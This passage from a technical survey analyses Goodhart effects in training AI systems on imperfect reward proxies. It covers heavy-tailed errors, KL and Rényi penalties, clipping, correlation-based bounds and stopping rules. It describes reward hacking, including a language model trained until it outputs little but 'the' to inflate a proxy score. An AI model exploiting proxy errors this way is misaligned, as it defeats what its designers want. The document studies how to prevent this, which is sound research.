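The right-hand side is the hazard rate of U, the rate at which the remaining options drop out as the threshold rises. A proxy is useful at high scores only if this rate stays high. At t = 10, raising the threshold by 0.1 removes about 43% of the remaining options if the error is normal and under 3% if it follows the power law.

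Neither theorem covers an exponential error. It is light-tailed, but its hazard rate is constant, so with an average error of 1 and a standard normal V, the mean V levels off at 1 as selection gets stronger. This is why the favourable theorem requires a tail lighter than any exponential.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. In all but one case, they gave V twice the standard deviation of X. V rose throughout when the error was normal. When the error was log-normal or followed Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails, V peaked at an n of roughly 100 or 1,000 in five of six combinations and then declined. V never rose much above zero when the error followed a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite. A heavy-tailed error can therefore go unnoticed under light selection, even when most of the variation in the proxy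 comes from V.

### Bounded goals and negative correlations

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the same kind of selection through the correlation between U and V among the options that pass. They call the failure weak if this correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative.

When V and X are both normal, the correlation among the top fraction q falls very slowly, roughly as 1/√(2 log(1/q)) times the ratio of the standard deviation of V to that of X. If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.71 over all options, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.22 among the top 0.01%. Yet the mean V rises from 1.9 in the top 1% to 2.8 in the top 0.01%, so a falling correlation among top scorers does not prove that selection has begun to do harm.

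They next take a V spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an exponential error. Once the threshold passes 1, every option needs some error to qualify, and the correlation is exactly zero from then on. The mean V stays at

1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ,

where 1/λ is the average error. That is 0.58 for an average error of 1 and 0.90 for an average error of 0.1. Further optimisation wastes effort but loses nothing.

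A power-law error makes the correlation negative. If the density of X falls as x^(−β), errors above a large value x exceed it by x/(β − 2) on average. Options with lower V need larger errors to reach the threshold, so those that pass overshoot it by more on average. For β = 3.5 and a threshold of 10, the average overshoot is about 6.7 for options with V = 0 and 6.0 for options with V = 1. The highest scorers among the selected options are therefore slightly worse than the others.

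This can happen even if the proxy looks excellent. Suppose β = 3.5 and the correlation between U and V over all options is 0.99. The mean V then peaks at about 0.97, when the top 3 to 4% of options pass. It drops to 0.94 for the top 1%, 0.83 for the top 0.1% and 0.67 for the top 0.01%, and continues back towards 0.5 as selection tightens further.

If V also follows a power law, the result depends on whether V or X has the heavier tail. When V does, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1, because an extreme score nearly always reflects an extreme V. When X does, the correlation eventually turns negative, but possibly only under very strong selection. In one example, where the error was much smaller than V for ordinary options, this happened only when about one option in four million passed. The proxy would have worked well in a test at moderate selection.

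El-Mhamdi and Hoang had no theorem for a log-normal error and a bounded V. Their numerical results suggested that V rises, falls and then rises again to a better value, though they doubted the computation's reliability. The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers this case and implies that V eventually returns to its base value, so any second rise is temporary.

### Getting around a KL penalty

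Language-model training usually uses a KL penalty rather than a threshold to keep the policy close to π₀, where the proxy is more accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if U has a heavy tail under π₀, some policies have an arbitrarily high average U and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π₀.

To build such a policy, pick a high level t and raise the total probability of all options with an error above t to a small number p. Every option above the level becomes likelier by the same factor, and every option below it becomes slightly less likely. The average error rises by at least about p · t. The divergence is close to

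p · log(p / P(X > t)).

If p = c/t, the average error rises by at least about c for any t, and the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases. Since c can be any number, the proxy can be raised by any amount this way.

The power-law error from the table shows how cheap this is.

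| Level t | Probability moved above t | Average error | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 15.5 | 0.0024 | 16 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 150 | 0.0000005 | 32 |

The same KL divergence barely raises V. If V is standard normal, a policy with KL divergence d can raise V's mean by at most √(2d), which is 0.07 for the first policy and 0.001 for the second. More generally, Kwa and colleagues show that the mean of any light-tailed quantity returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. So U can grow without limit while V ends up no higher than under π₀. The argument holds even if V and X are dependent, but it requires V to be light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post on the same result, notes that nothing is guaranteed if V is heavy-tailed, because a tiny divergence could then also change V substantially.

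Kwa and colleagues prove that a language model can implement a policy defined over complete outputs, even though it chooses one token at a time. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts therefore corresponds to a rule for choosing each token, and the divergences at the individual choices add up to the divergence between the distributions of texts.

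Raising β does not help. The average reward can be made arbitrarily large while the penalty approaches zero, so the penalised objective has no maximum for any β, as noted in the post.

With a light-tailed error, the same objective can work well. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution, then the mean of V under the optimal policy π* goes to infinity as β goes to zero. This policy multiplies the probability of each option by exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), up to a constant. Because X and V are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so the mean of V is the same as if the designer had optimised V directly with that β.

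This argument requires E[exp(U/β)] to be finite for every β, which is a stronger condition than the usual definition of a light tail. If the error is exponential with mean 1, the expectation is infinite when β is 1 or less, and the objective then has no maximum. As with thresholds, the argument is reliable when the error's tail is lighter than any exponential.

### Whether training finds the bad policies

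The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist and that no KL penalty, however large, rules them out. Kwa and colleagues stress that training may not find them. Policies with vanishing divergence are one of many families that achieve a high objective, and which one training reaches depends on how it proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow large, in which case V might grow as well. Training also can't reinforce an extreme error until it encounters one, and an option that π₀ produces once in 10³⁰ draws will not turn up by chance.

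They do describe settings in which a collapse of V seems likely. In one, training adjusts β to hold the divergence at a fixed value, which is a common practice. V is then bounded, because a fixed divergence can move a light-tailed quantity only so far. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits an error and how large the exploited errors are. Suppose that V is standard normal, the error follows the power law above, and the policy exploits errors in 1% of its outputs. Lowering average V by one unit frees half a nat of divergence. Using that half nat for more extreme errors at the same frequency makes them about 17 million times larger, so a policy that maximises U would give up the unit of V.

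They also produced the effect by training a language model with one billion parameters on a proxy with a heavy-tailed error. The proxy added an error based on how often the word "the" appeared to the score of a reward model that stood in for V. The training held the divergence near a target and did not clip the reward. Partway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy exceeded one billion. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such a policy if the error is easy to exploit. It does not show how common such errors are, because the researchers designed this one themselves, and they note that the result depends on the training settings.

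### What independence contributes

The theorems of Kwa and colleagues differ in whether they assume independence.

| Pressure | Condition on tails | Independence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small KL divergence | U heavy | No | Some policies have unlimited U |
| Small KL divergence | U heavy, V light | No | For these policies, V is no better than under π₀ |
| KL penalty, β → 0 | X and V light | Yes | V grows without limit |
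| Threshold, t → ∞ | X subexponential, V sufficiently lighter | Yes | V returns to its base value |
| Threshold, t → ∞ | X lighter than exponential | Yes | V grows without limit |

Knowing only that errors are light-tailed is therefore not enough.

If the error is independent of V, selecting for U ≥ t can never lower the average V, even when the error is heavy-tailed. An option with a higher V needs less error to pass the threshold, so it always has at least as good a chance of passing. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post that preceded the paper, leaves the proof as an exercise. One reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because the theorems predict an outcome only as bad as not optimising at all. The objection is fair for thresholds and independent errors, but selection can do much worse without independence.

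Kwa and colleagues warn that intuitively obvious conditions weaker than independence fail. Thomas, one of the paper's authors, had suggested that it might be enough for the error to be light-tailed at each value of V, if it was otherwise well behaved, but they give a counterexample. V is standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The proxy is unbiased at every value of V and the error is always light-tailed. Yet V does not grow without limit, because a high score is far more likely to come from a large error within that band than from an exceptional V. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because selection favours the top of the band, but V stops growing in either case.

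Changing the noisy band slightly, so that it runs from −2 to −1, makes the outcome worse than no selection. The average V of the selected options then approaches −1, compared with 0 under π₀. The designer would need to know for which options the proxy is least reliable, and that cannot be inferred from the shape of the error's tail.

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, V is never positive, and −V follows an exponential distribution. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but its tail becomes slightly heavier as V gets worse, with the exponent β falling from 5 towards 4. As the threshold rises, selection favours the options with the heaviest error tails, which are the worst ones, and the average V of the selected options goes to minus infinity. Checking the error's mean and variance at every value of V would not reveal this problem.

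There are good reasons to expect the error to depend on V in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers a human who rates research plans. Complicated plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate, so large errors would tend to accompany extreme values of V. Dependence could also help, since some very good results, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. A review under the post objects more broadly that proxies usually fail by moving into a domain where they no longer track the goal. An expert may judge ordinary proposals well but be completely misled by a cleverly manipulative one, and that kind of error is very different from independent noise.

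Dependence between the error and the true score may also explain why over-optimisation occurs in language models. Gao and colleagues found that the true score eventually fell, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true score. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike, though they cannot rule out that their search missed heavy tails.

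### Strong, weak and benign cases

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies outcomes by what happens to V as the threshold rises.

- No Goodhart effect: U stays correlated with V among the selected options, and V approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but V still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the average V stays below some level short of its maximum.
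- Strong: the average V approaches its minimum.

These labels differ from those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, which depend on the sign of the correlation. A power-law error that lowers V from its peak back to the base value is strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one.

If V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, then for high thresholds

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (var(V) + cov(V, X)) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2 cov(V, X)).

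Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V has a larger variance than X, which makes the coefficient positive whatever the covariance, so the case is benign. Without this assumption, the coefficient can be negative. If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the coefficient is −0.25, so options selected for scores above 100 have an average V of about −25. Both variables are normal, so light tails alone do not prevent harm. This failure can be detected in advance, because the coefficient's numerator is the covariance between U and V. In the jointly normal case, a designer who has established that U and V are positively correlated under π₀ knows that selection will help.

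With heavy-tailed errors, dependence between V and the error X can produce the strong case. In their example, V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors occur mostly where V is small. Overall, X follows a power law. If P(X > x) = x⁻² for x above 1, options with U > 100 have an average V of about 1/10,000. If P(X > x) = x⁻⁴, a lighter tail, the average is about 1/100,000,000. The lighter tail does more damage here because it makes a very large error stronger evidence that V is close to zero. So comparing tails does not always rank proxies correctly when V and X are dependent.

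### Rényi penalties

KL divergence fails against heavy tails because it increases too little when a policy makes a rare option enormously more likely. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is 16 nats for the first of the two policies in the KL table and 32 for the second, so a modest limit on it would exclude both. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, analyse what happens when such a limit replaces the one on KL.

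They maximise the average U subject to a Rényi divergence of at most ε, for some order α > 1. Unless ε is large enough to put all the probability on the top-scoring options, the optimal policy has the density ratio

w(y) ∝ max(U(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

with t chosen to use up the budget. Options that score below t disappear. Above t, the ratio grows as a power of the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. At α = 2, an option that beats the cut-off by 100 gains 100 times as much as one that beats it by 1. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the factor would be e⁹⁹. As α increases, the exponent goes to zero and all options above the cut-off gain equally, which is the quantiliser's rule.

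Their bound depends on a tail parameter θ. The proxy's distance from its mean under π₀ must have a tail no heavier than a multiple of exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some scale K. A value of θ = 2 corresponds to a normal tail, θ = 1 to an exponential one, and values below 1 to heavy tails. For any policy π,

E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · (D + k)^(1/θ) + 2),

where D is the Rényi divergence, C measures the scale of the proxy, and k depends only on α and θ. At large divergences the bound grows as the square root of D for a normal tail and as the square of D when θ = 1/2. A fixed budget therefore limits how far the proxy can rise even when its tail is heavy, which a KL budget can't do.

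The formula is more useful for this rate of growth than for its values. At zero divergence the policy is π₀ and the gain must be zero, but the bound still exceeds 2C. The formula also doesn't cover power laws, whose tails are heavier than this family allows for any θ. A Rényi limit can still bound the average error under a power law if the error has enough finite moments. For example, the error in the KL table has a mean square of 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average to exp(D/2) at order 2. This bound belongs with the chi-squared guarantees.

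Zhang and colleagues apply the same bound to best-of-n, whose Rényi divergence is at most about log n for large n. The gain in U is then at most of order (log n)^(1/θ). For θ = 1/2, (log n)² is about 21 at n = 100 and 85 at n = 10,000. So best-of-n can inflate a heavy-tailed proxy, but only gradually as n grows.

These results all limit how far the proxy can rise, but none guarantees any gain in V. If V were the same for every option, U would be error plus a constant, and the bound would still hold. To protect V, a designer could apply the bound to X instead of U. V would then be at least U minus the largest average error that the budget allows, as with a quantiliser. But the designer would need to know the tail of X, which no one can measure from proxy scores alone. The tail of U is only indirect evidence, since heavy tails in V and X could cancel out in the sum, though Kwa and colleagues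 consider this unlikely. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, scores from a second reward model standing in for V held up better under Rényi penalties than under KL, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Clipping the reward

A simpler defence is to cap the proxy at some level B, so that every option with U ≥ B gets the same score. A bounded reward can't have a heavy tail, so no policy can gain much by moving a tiny probability onto extreme options. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents their catastrophic case.

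The choice of B still matters. As the KL penalty on a clipped reward goes to zero, the optimal policy draws from the options with U ≥ B in proportion to π₀. This is equivalent to selecting with a threshold at B, so the table of thresholds gives the average V in this limit. With the power-law error, the average V is 1.28 when the reward is clipped at 2, but only 0.28 when clipped at 10. With the normal error, any cap prevents some gains in V. Choosing B well therefore requires some knowledge of how V behaves at different scores.

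Clipping does the most harm when V itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward should be its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so much of what matters lies in rare, very large gains and losses. If the reward is confined to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to prefer an enormous gain to one that just reaches the upper limit, or to avoid ruin more carefully than a loss that just reaches the lower one. In the notation U = V + X, clipping removes large positive errors but introduces large negative ones on the best options, and it scores the worst options too highly.

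The loss from clipping is large if the two distributions in the table are swapped, so that V follows the power law and the error is standard normal. An extreme score then nearly always reflects a high V, and selecting options with U ≥ 20 gives an average V of about 30. If the reward is clipped at 2, the average V under unlimited optimisation pressure is only 1.7.

Clipping does little harm where large rewards do not reflect large differences in what the designer wants. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, for instance, commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. A designer can't tell from the proxy scores alone whether to clip, because a heavy-tailed U can come from a heavy-tailed X, which calls for clipping, or from a heavy-tailed V, which calls for keeping the large scores.

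## Guarantees from a correlation or an angle

The correlation between U and V under π₀ is easier to learn than the tails of V and X, because the designer can draw ordinary samples and have people assess V for them. A positive covariance guarantees that a small amount of optimisation helps. The correlation and a measure of how far the policy has moved from π₀ together limit how far V can fall.

### Why a small step helps

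Under exponential tilting with pressure λ = 1/β, the average true value is

E_λ[V] = Σ π₀(y) · V(y) · exp(λU(y)) / Σ π₀(y) · exp(λU(y)).

Differentiating exp(λU) with respect to λ multiplies it by U, so the quotient rule gives

dE_λ[V]/dλ = E_λ[U·V] − E_λ[U] · E_λ[V] = cov_λ(U, V),

where all averages are under the current policy and must be finite. If U and V have a positive covariance under π₀, a small enough increase in λ therefore raises V. V can reach a peak or the bottom of a dip only where the covariance is zero.

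Since U = V + X, the covariance of U and V equals var(V) + cov(V, X). It is positive whenever cov(V, X) is above −var(V), even if the error X is large and depends on V. For small steps, the KL divergence is about λ² · var(U)/2. The gain in V is therefore about r · σ_V · √(2 · KL), where r is the correlation between U and V and σ_V is the standard deviation of V under π₀.

If U and V are jointly normal, tilting shifts their means but leaves their covariance unchanged, so the mean of V keeps rising if it rises at all. For other distributions, tilting can change the sign of the covariance. Suppose a model gives an ordinary answer (U = V = 0) 50% of the time, a good answer (U = V = 1) 49.9% of the time and an exploit (U = 3, V = −5) 0.1% of the time. The correlation between U and V is 0.88.

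| Pressure 1/β | Share of exploits | Mean U | Mean V | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 0.89 | 0.63 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.36 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 44% | 1.84 | −1.64 | −2.97 |

V peaks at 0.67 when the pressure is about 1.13 and exploits make up only 1.4% of the answers. It drops below its starting value at a pressure of about 1.83 and eventually approaches −5. The covariance under π₀ correctly predicts the initial rise in V, but not where V peaks.

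### A lower bound from the correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a bound that holds at any distance from π₀. They call U an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with V is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They wanted a condition that realistic proxies could meet. A limit on the largest error would exclude proxies that are badly wrong in a few states, and earlier work had found that only a rescaled copy of the true reward could be impossible to exploit.

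For an r-correlated proxy, they prove that

(E_π[V] − E_π₀[V]) / σ_V ≥ (1/r) · ( (E_π[U] − E_π₀[U]) / σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The averages are over the policies' occupancy measures, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between those measures. The policy π must never visit a state-action pair that π₀ never visits.

To prove this, put both quantities in standard units: u = (U − E_π₀[U]) / σ_U and v = (V − E_π₀[V]) / σ_V. Under π₀, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is r. The remainder e = u − r·v then has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Moving from π₀ to π changes the average of e by E_π₀[(w − 1) · e], where w is the density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most

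√(E_π₀[(w − 1)²]) · √(E_π₀[e²]) = √(χ²) · √(1 − r²).

If Δu and Δv are the changes in the averages of u and v, then the change in e is Δu − r·Δv, and rearranging the inequality gives the bound. The proof requires finite variances, but not light tails or independence.

Take r = 0.6 and χ² = 0.25. The policy with density ratio w = 1 + 0.5u has this divergence, provided that no option scores more than two standard deviations below average. It raises U by 0.5 standard deviations, so the bound guarantees a gain in V of

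(1/0.6) · (0.5 − 0.8 · 0.5) = 0.167 standard deviations.

The actual gain is E_π₀[0.5u · v] = 0.5r = 0.3, whatever else is true of V, and the bound guarantees only slightly more than half of this gain.

Despite the factor 1/r, a weaker correlation lowers the largest guarantee the bound can give. Δu can never exceed √(χ²), so the bound is at most √(χ²) · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which increases with r. The linear reweighting reaches this maximum, which is 0.167 for these values of r and χ².

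For training, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise E_π[U] − σ_U · √(1 − r²) · √(χ²). The bound is zero for the base policy, so any policy that beats it on this objective also has a higher V. They define reward hacking as a lower V than the base policy's. A policy can avoid reward hacking by this definition even if V has passed its peak, as in the table at a pressure of 1.5.

### Optimising against the worst true objective

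Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly. In their max-min problem, the designer chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the most damaging V that has correlation r with U under π₀. The mean and variance of V are fixed, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The solution gives

Δv ≥ r·Δu − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (Δu)²).

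For the linear reweighting, (Δu)² equals χ², so the second term is zero and the guarantee is the full 0.3.

The formula has a simple geometric meaning. Treat u, v and w − 1 as vectors, and use the average of their products under π₀ as the inner product. Then u and v have length 1 and the angle between them is θ = arccos r, or 53 degrees for r = 0.6. The vector w − 1 has length √(χ²), and its angle φ with u satisfies cos φ = Δu/√(χ²). The worst v points directly away from w − 1 as far as its angle with u allows, so the guaranteed gain is

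√(χ²) · cos(θ + φ).

This V is low for options whose probability has risen more than their scores would explain. A policy that reweights options in proportion to their scores has φ = 0, so the adversary has nothing to exploit.

The guarantee is positive when θ + φ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently when Δu/√(χ²) exceeds √(1 − r²). The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is positive under the same condition, so both bounds guarantee improvement for the same policies. The max-min formula guarantees a larger gain.

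The table applies this condition to some common selection rules, assuming that scores are normal under π₀. The gains are in standard deviations.

| Rule | Gain in U | √(χ²) | r needed for any guarantee | Guaranteed gain in V at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Best-of-100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 | −0.60 |
| Threshold, top 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
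| Threshold, top 10% | 1.75 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Threshold, top 1% | 2.67 | 9.95 | 0.96 | −1.78 |

If U and V were jointly normal with r = 0.9, selecting the top 1% would raise V by 2.4 standard deviations. In the worst case with the same r, it lowers V by 1.78 standard deviations. The results differ because very different proxies can have the same correlation, as with the normal and power-law errors compared in the previous section. No bound based on r alone can distinguish these cases.

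A designer who knows more about V can restrict the adversary. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that V is a sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights. For traffic control, the features might be speed, commute time and the distance between cars. The adversary can then choose only the weights, which makes the policy less cautious and lets the designer see which weights do the most damage. The restriction helps only if the known features include the ones that matter.

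### Why the penalty uses occupancy measures

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in the occupancy measure, whereas the usual KL penalty compares the policies' choices in each state. Small changes in those choices can add up, as with the share trader. In Laidlaw and colleagues' example, a controller administers insulin to a diabetic patient. If its proxy includes the cost of insulin, the controller may learn to give slightly less each time, until the patient's glucose level is far outside the healthy range.

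The environment they use in their proof has four states:

| State | V | U | Share of time under π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 10% |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 10% |

These shares give a correlation of 0.6. The agent has a real choice only in state 3, where it can stay or move permanently to state 4. Under π₀ it moves with probability 0.01 at each step. Suppose a new policy doubles this to 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time in state 3 falls to 6.7% and the share in state 4 rises to 13.3%, so U rises by 0.066 and V falls by the same amount.

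The average KL divergence between the two policies' choices is only about 0.0003, so a penalty with β = 1 would hardly reduce the gain in U. The chi-squared divergence between the policies' occupancy measures is 0.0225, so the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues is 0.8 · √0.0225 = 0.12. This is larger than the gain and rules out the change.

They prove that changing the penalty on choices cannot solve this problem in general. For any r between 0 and 1 and any penalty that increases with an f-divergence (a family that includes KL and chi-squared) between the action distributions, some environment has a policy that improves the penalised objective but lowers V.

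The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes one response to each prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained models over long conversations or with tools.

### Differences that the agent cannot influence

A positive correlation may come from differences that the agent has no power to change. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are equally likely under π₀. The agent can choose between A and B, but C results from a situation that offers no choice. Consider two possible true objectives, V₁ and V₂:

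| Outcome | U | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 |

V₁ and V₂ both have a correlation of 0.5 with U. Choosing A instead of B raises U and V₁ but lowers V₂. The designer cannot tell from the correlation which of the two is the true objective.

Laidlaw and colleagues use U and V₁ in this kind of environment to prove that sometimes no policy can raise their bound above zero, even though some policy improves both U and V. Reweighting outcomes in proportion to U would mean making C less likely, which the agent cannot do. Shifting probability from B to A gives Δu/√(χ²) = 0.5, but a guarantee at r = 0.5 requires a ratio above 0.87.

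A language model usually has no control over its prompts, so the slope of V under tilting is the covariance between U and V within each prompt, averaged over prompts. A reward model that mostly distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones could correlate highly with V overall and still not help choose between answers to the same prompt. The designer should therefore collect several answers to each prompt and compare U with V among them.

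### Rewards as vectors and policies as points

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure of similarity between reward functions that ignores differences no policy can affect. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a reward function is a vector with one number for each state-action pair. A policy's occupancy measure is a vector in the same space, listing the policy's expected discounted visits to each pair. Multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results gives the policy's expected total reward.

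The points for all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. With two states and two actions, each point has four coordinates, but the polytope is two-dimensional. Karwowski and colleagues project U and V onto the directions in which the polytope extends and measure the angle θ between the projections. The angle is zero exactly when U and V rank all policies in the same order. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, the only available direction is from B to A, so the angle between U and V₁ is zero and the angle between U and V₂ is 180 degrees.

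The polytope also explains why V can rise and then fall. Suppose optimisation starts at a point inside the polytope, such as a policy that acts at random, and always moves in the direction that raises U fastest. While the path stays inside, it follows the projection of U, so V rises if θ is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it must turn to follow that face. The new direction still raises U but may lower V.

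For example, suppose the polytope is a polygon, U and V have length 1, and V points 40 degrees anticlockwise from U. The path meets an edge perpendicular to the direction halfway between U and V, and turns 70 degrees clockwise to keep raising U. Each unit of distance along the edge then raises U by cos 70° ≈ 0.34 and lowers V by the same amount, because the path is now 110 degrees from V.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that under this kind of optimisation, U increases less per unit of distance as the path turns from face to face. Each turn takes the path's direction further from that of U, so V becomes more likely to fall.

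### When to stop

Their stopping rule requires only an upper bound on θ. For any two policies A and B, they prove that some V within an angle θ of U ranks A above B exactly when

(gain in U from A to B) / (distance from A to B) < sin θ · (length of the projected U).

The optimiser should therefore stop before the first step that satisfies this inequality. In the polygon example, the threshold is sin 40° = 0.64. The gain per unit of distance is 1 inside the polygon and 0.34 along the edge, so the optimiser stops at the edge, just before V would start to fall. If θ could be as large as 80 degrees, the optimiser would have to stop as soon as its direction was more than 10 degrees away from U.

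This is the condition from the max-min formula with a different measure of distance. A move is certain to help if its angle with U is less than 90 degrees minus θ. Laidlaw and Liu weight each state-action pair by how often π₀ visits it, while Karwowski and colleagues weight all pairs equally. Karwowski and colleagues also apply the condition to each step, so V never falls along the path, whereas the correlation bounds compare only the final policy with π₀.

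If the gain in U per unit of distance decreases along the path, the rule stops at the point with the highest guaranteed V. Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective for finding the best policy off the path. It is the component of the policy's vector along U minus tan θ times the length of the perpendicular component. Dividing the max-min formula by r gives an expression of the same form, Δu − tan θ · √(χ² − (Δu)²).

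The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any V within the angle θ would fall, even if almost all the others would still rise. In the simulations of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### What the correlation and the angle cost to learn

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from samples of π₀ whose V is known, then calculating a confidence interval with the standard Fisher transformation. If the measured correlation is 0.6, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71 with 100 samples and from 0.56 to 0.64 with 1,000. A lower r gives a lower guarantee for any policy that raises U, so the cautious choice is to use the bottom of the interval.

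A designer who trained the proxy on known values of V may already have a lower bound on the correlation r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the average of X² under π₀ is at most ε times the variance of V, then r is at least 1 − ε. For ε below 1, the bound can be tightened to √(1 − ε), because U's average squared error cannot be smaller than that of the best linear prediction of V from U, which is (1 − r²) · var(V). An average squared error of 36% of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

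These estimates can badly overstate r if large errors are rare. In the earlier example, 100 samples would miss the exploit 90% of the time. U would then equal V in every sample, so the measured correlation would be 1 and the penalty would be zero.

Smaller overestimates can also cause harm. A designer who believes that r is 0.9 would expect selecting the top 10% of normally distributed scores to raise V by at least 0.52 standard deviations. If r is really 0.6, V could fall by 0.89. Underestimating r is safer but keeps the policy closer to π₀ than necessary.

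The angle θ is harder to estimate because it gives equal weight to options that π₀ almost never produces. For a single choice, its cosine is the correlation between U and V when all options are equally likely. In the exploit example, this correlation is −0.88, which gives an angle of 152 degrees, although the correlation under π₀ is +0.88. A designer who relied on the angle would not optimise and would miss the initial rise in V from 0.49 to 0.67. For a language model, meaningless strings of text would dominate the equally weighted correlation. The angle is better suited to small environments where an expert can assess V for all kinds of states.

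Overstating θ makes the optimiser stop too soon, but V still never falls. Understating it can remove this protection. In the polygon example, a designer who believed θ was at most 15 degrees would use a threshold of 0.26. The gain along the edge is 0.34, so the optimiser would continue while V fell.

The methods based on r also need the density ratio between the new policy and π₀. Laidlaw and Liu both estimate it with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. Liu and colleagues prove a bound in which one part of the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes 16 times as many samples. They also found that the original training procedure updated the second network too little, and the resulting policies visited states that π₀ never did.

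If π₀ never visits a state, the correlation puts no limit on how low V can be there. The theorems exclude policies that visit such states, and their true chi-squared divergence from π₀ is infinite, but an estimate from samples can be finite and small. If π₀ never produced the exploit, the correlation would be 1. The penalty's weight, √(1 − r²), would then be zero, and nothing in the training objective would keep the policy away from the exploit.

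## When to stop best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n can return only responses that π₀ produces, and its density ratios follow a known formula. The designer chooses only the number of samples, n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows roughly how large n should be. It treats one prompt at a time and assumes that U and V both lie between 0 and R.

### Error and coverage

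Their calculation needs two numbers. One is the proxy's mean squared error on ordinary responses,

ε² = E_π₀[X²].

The other is coverage, which measures how readily π₀ produces good responses. To define it, pick a policy π* whose results would be worth matching, the comparator. Coverage is the comparator's average density ratio,

C = E_π*[π*(y) / π₀(y)],

which equals its chi-squared divergence from π₀ plus 1. Suppose that 1/16 of the base model's answers to a maths problem are correct, and the comparator draws only from these, in the same proportions as π₀. Every correct answer is then 16 times as likely as under π₀, so C = 16. On a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, C would be 1,000.

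These numbers limit what any selection method can achieve. Take any method and any coverage level C of at least 16 that some policy reaches. Huang and colleagues prove that there is a V and a U with mean squared error ε² for which the method falls short of a comparator with coverage at most C by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

More samples can't remove this shortfall, because the method never observes V.

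### Two opposed terms

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the comparator is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²),

provided that n is at least a constant times C · log(R/ε).

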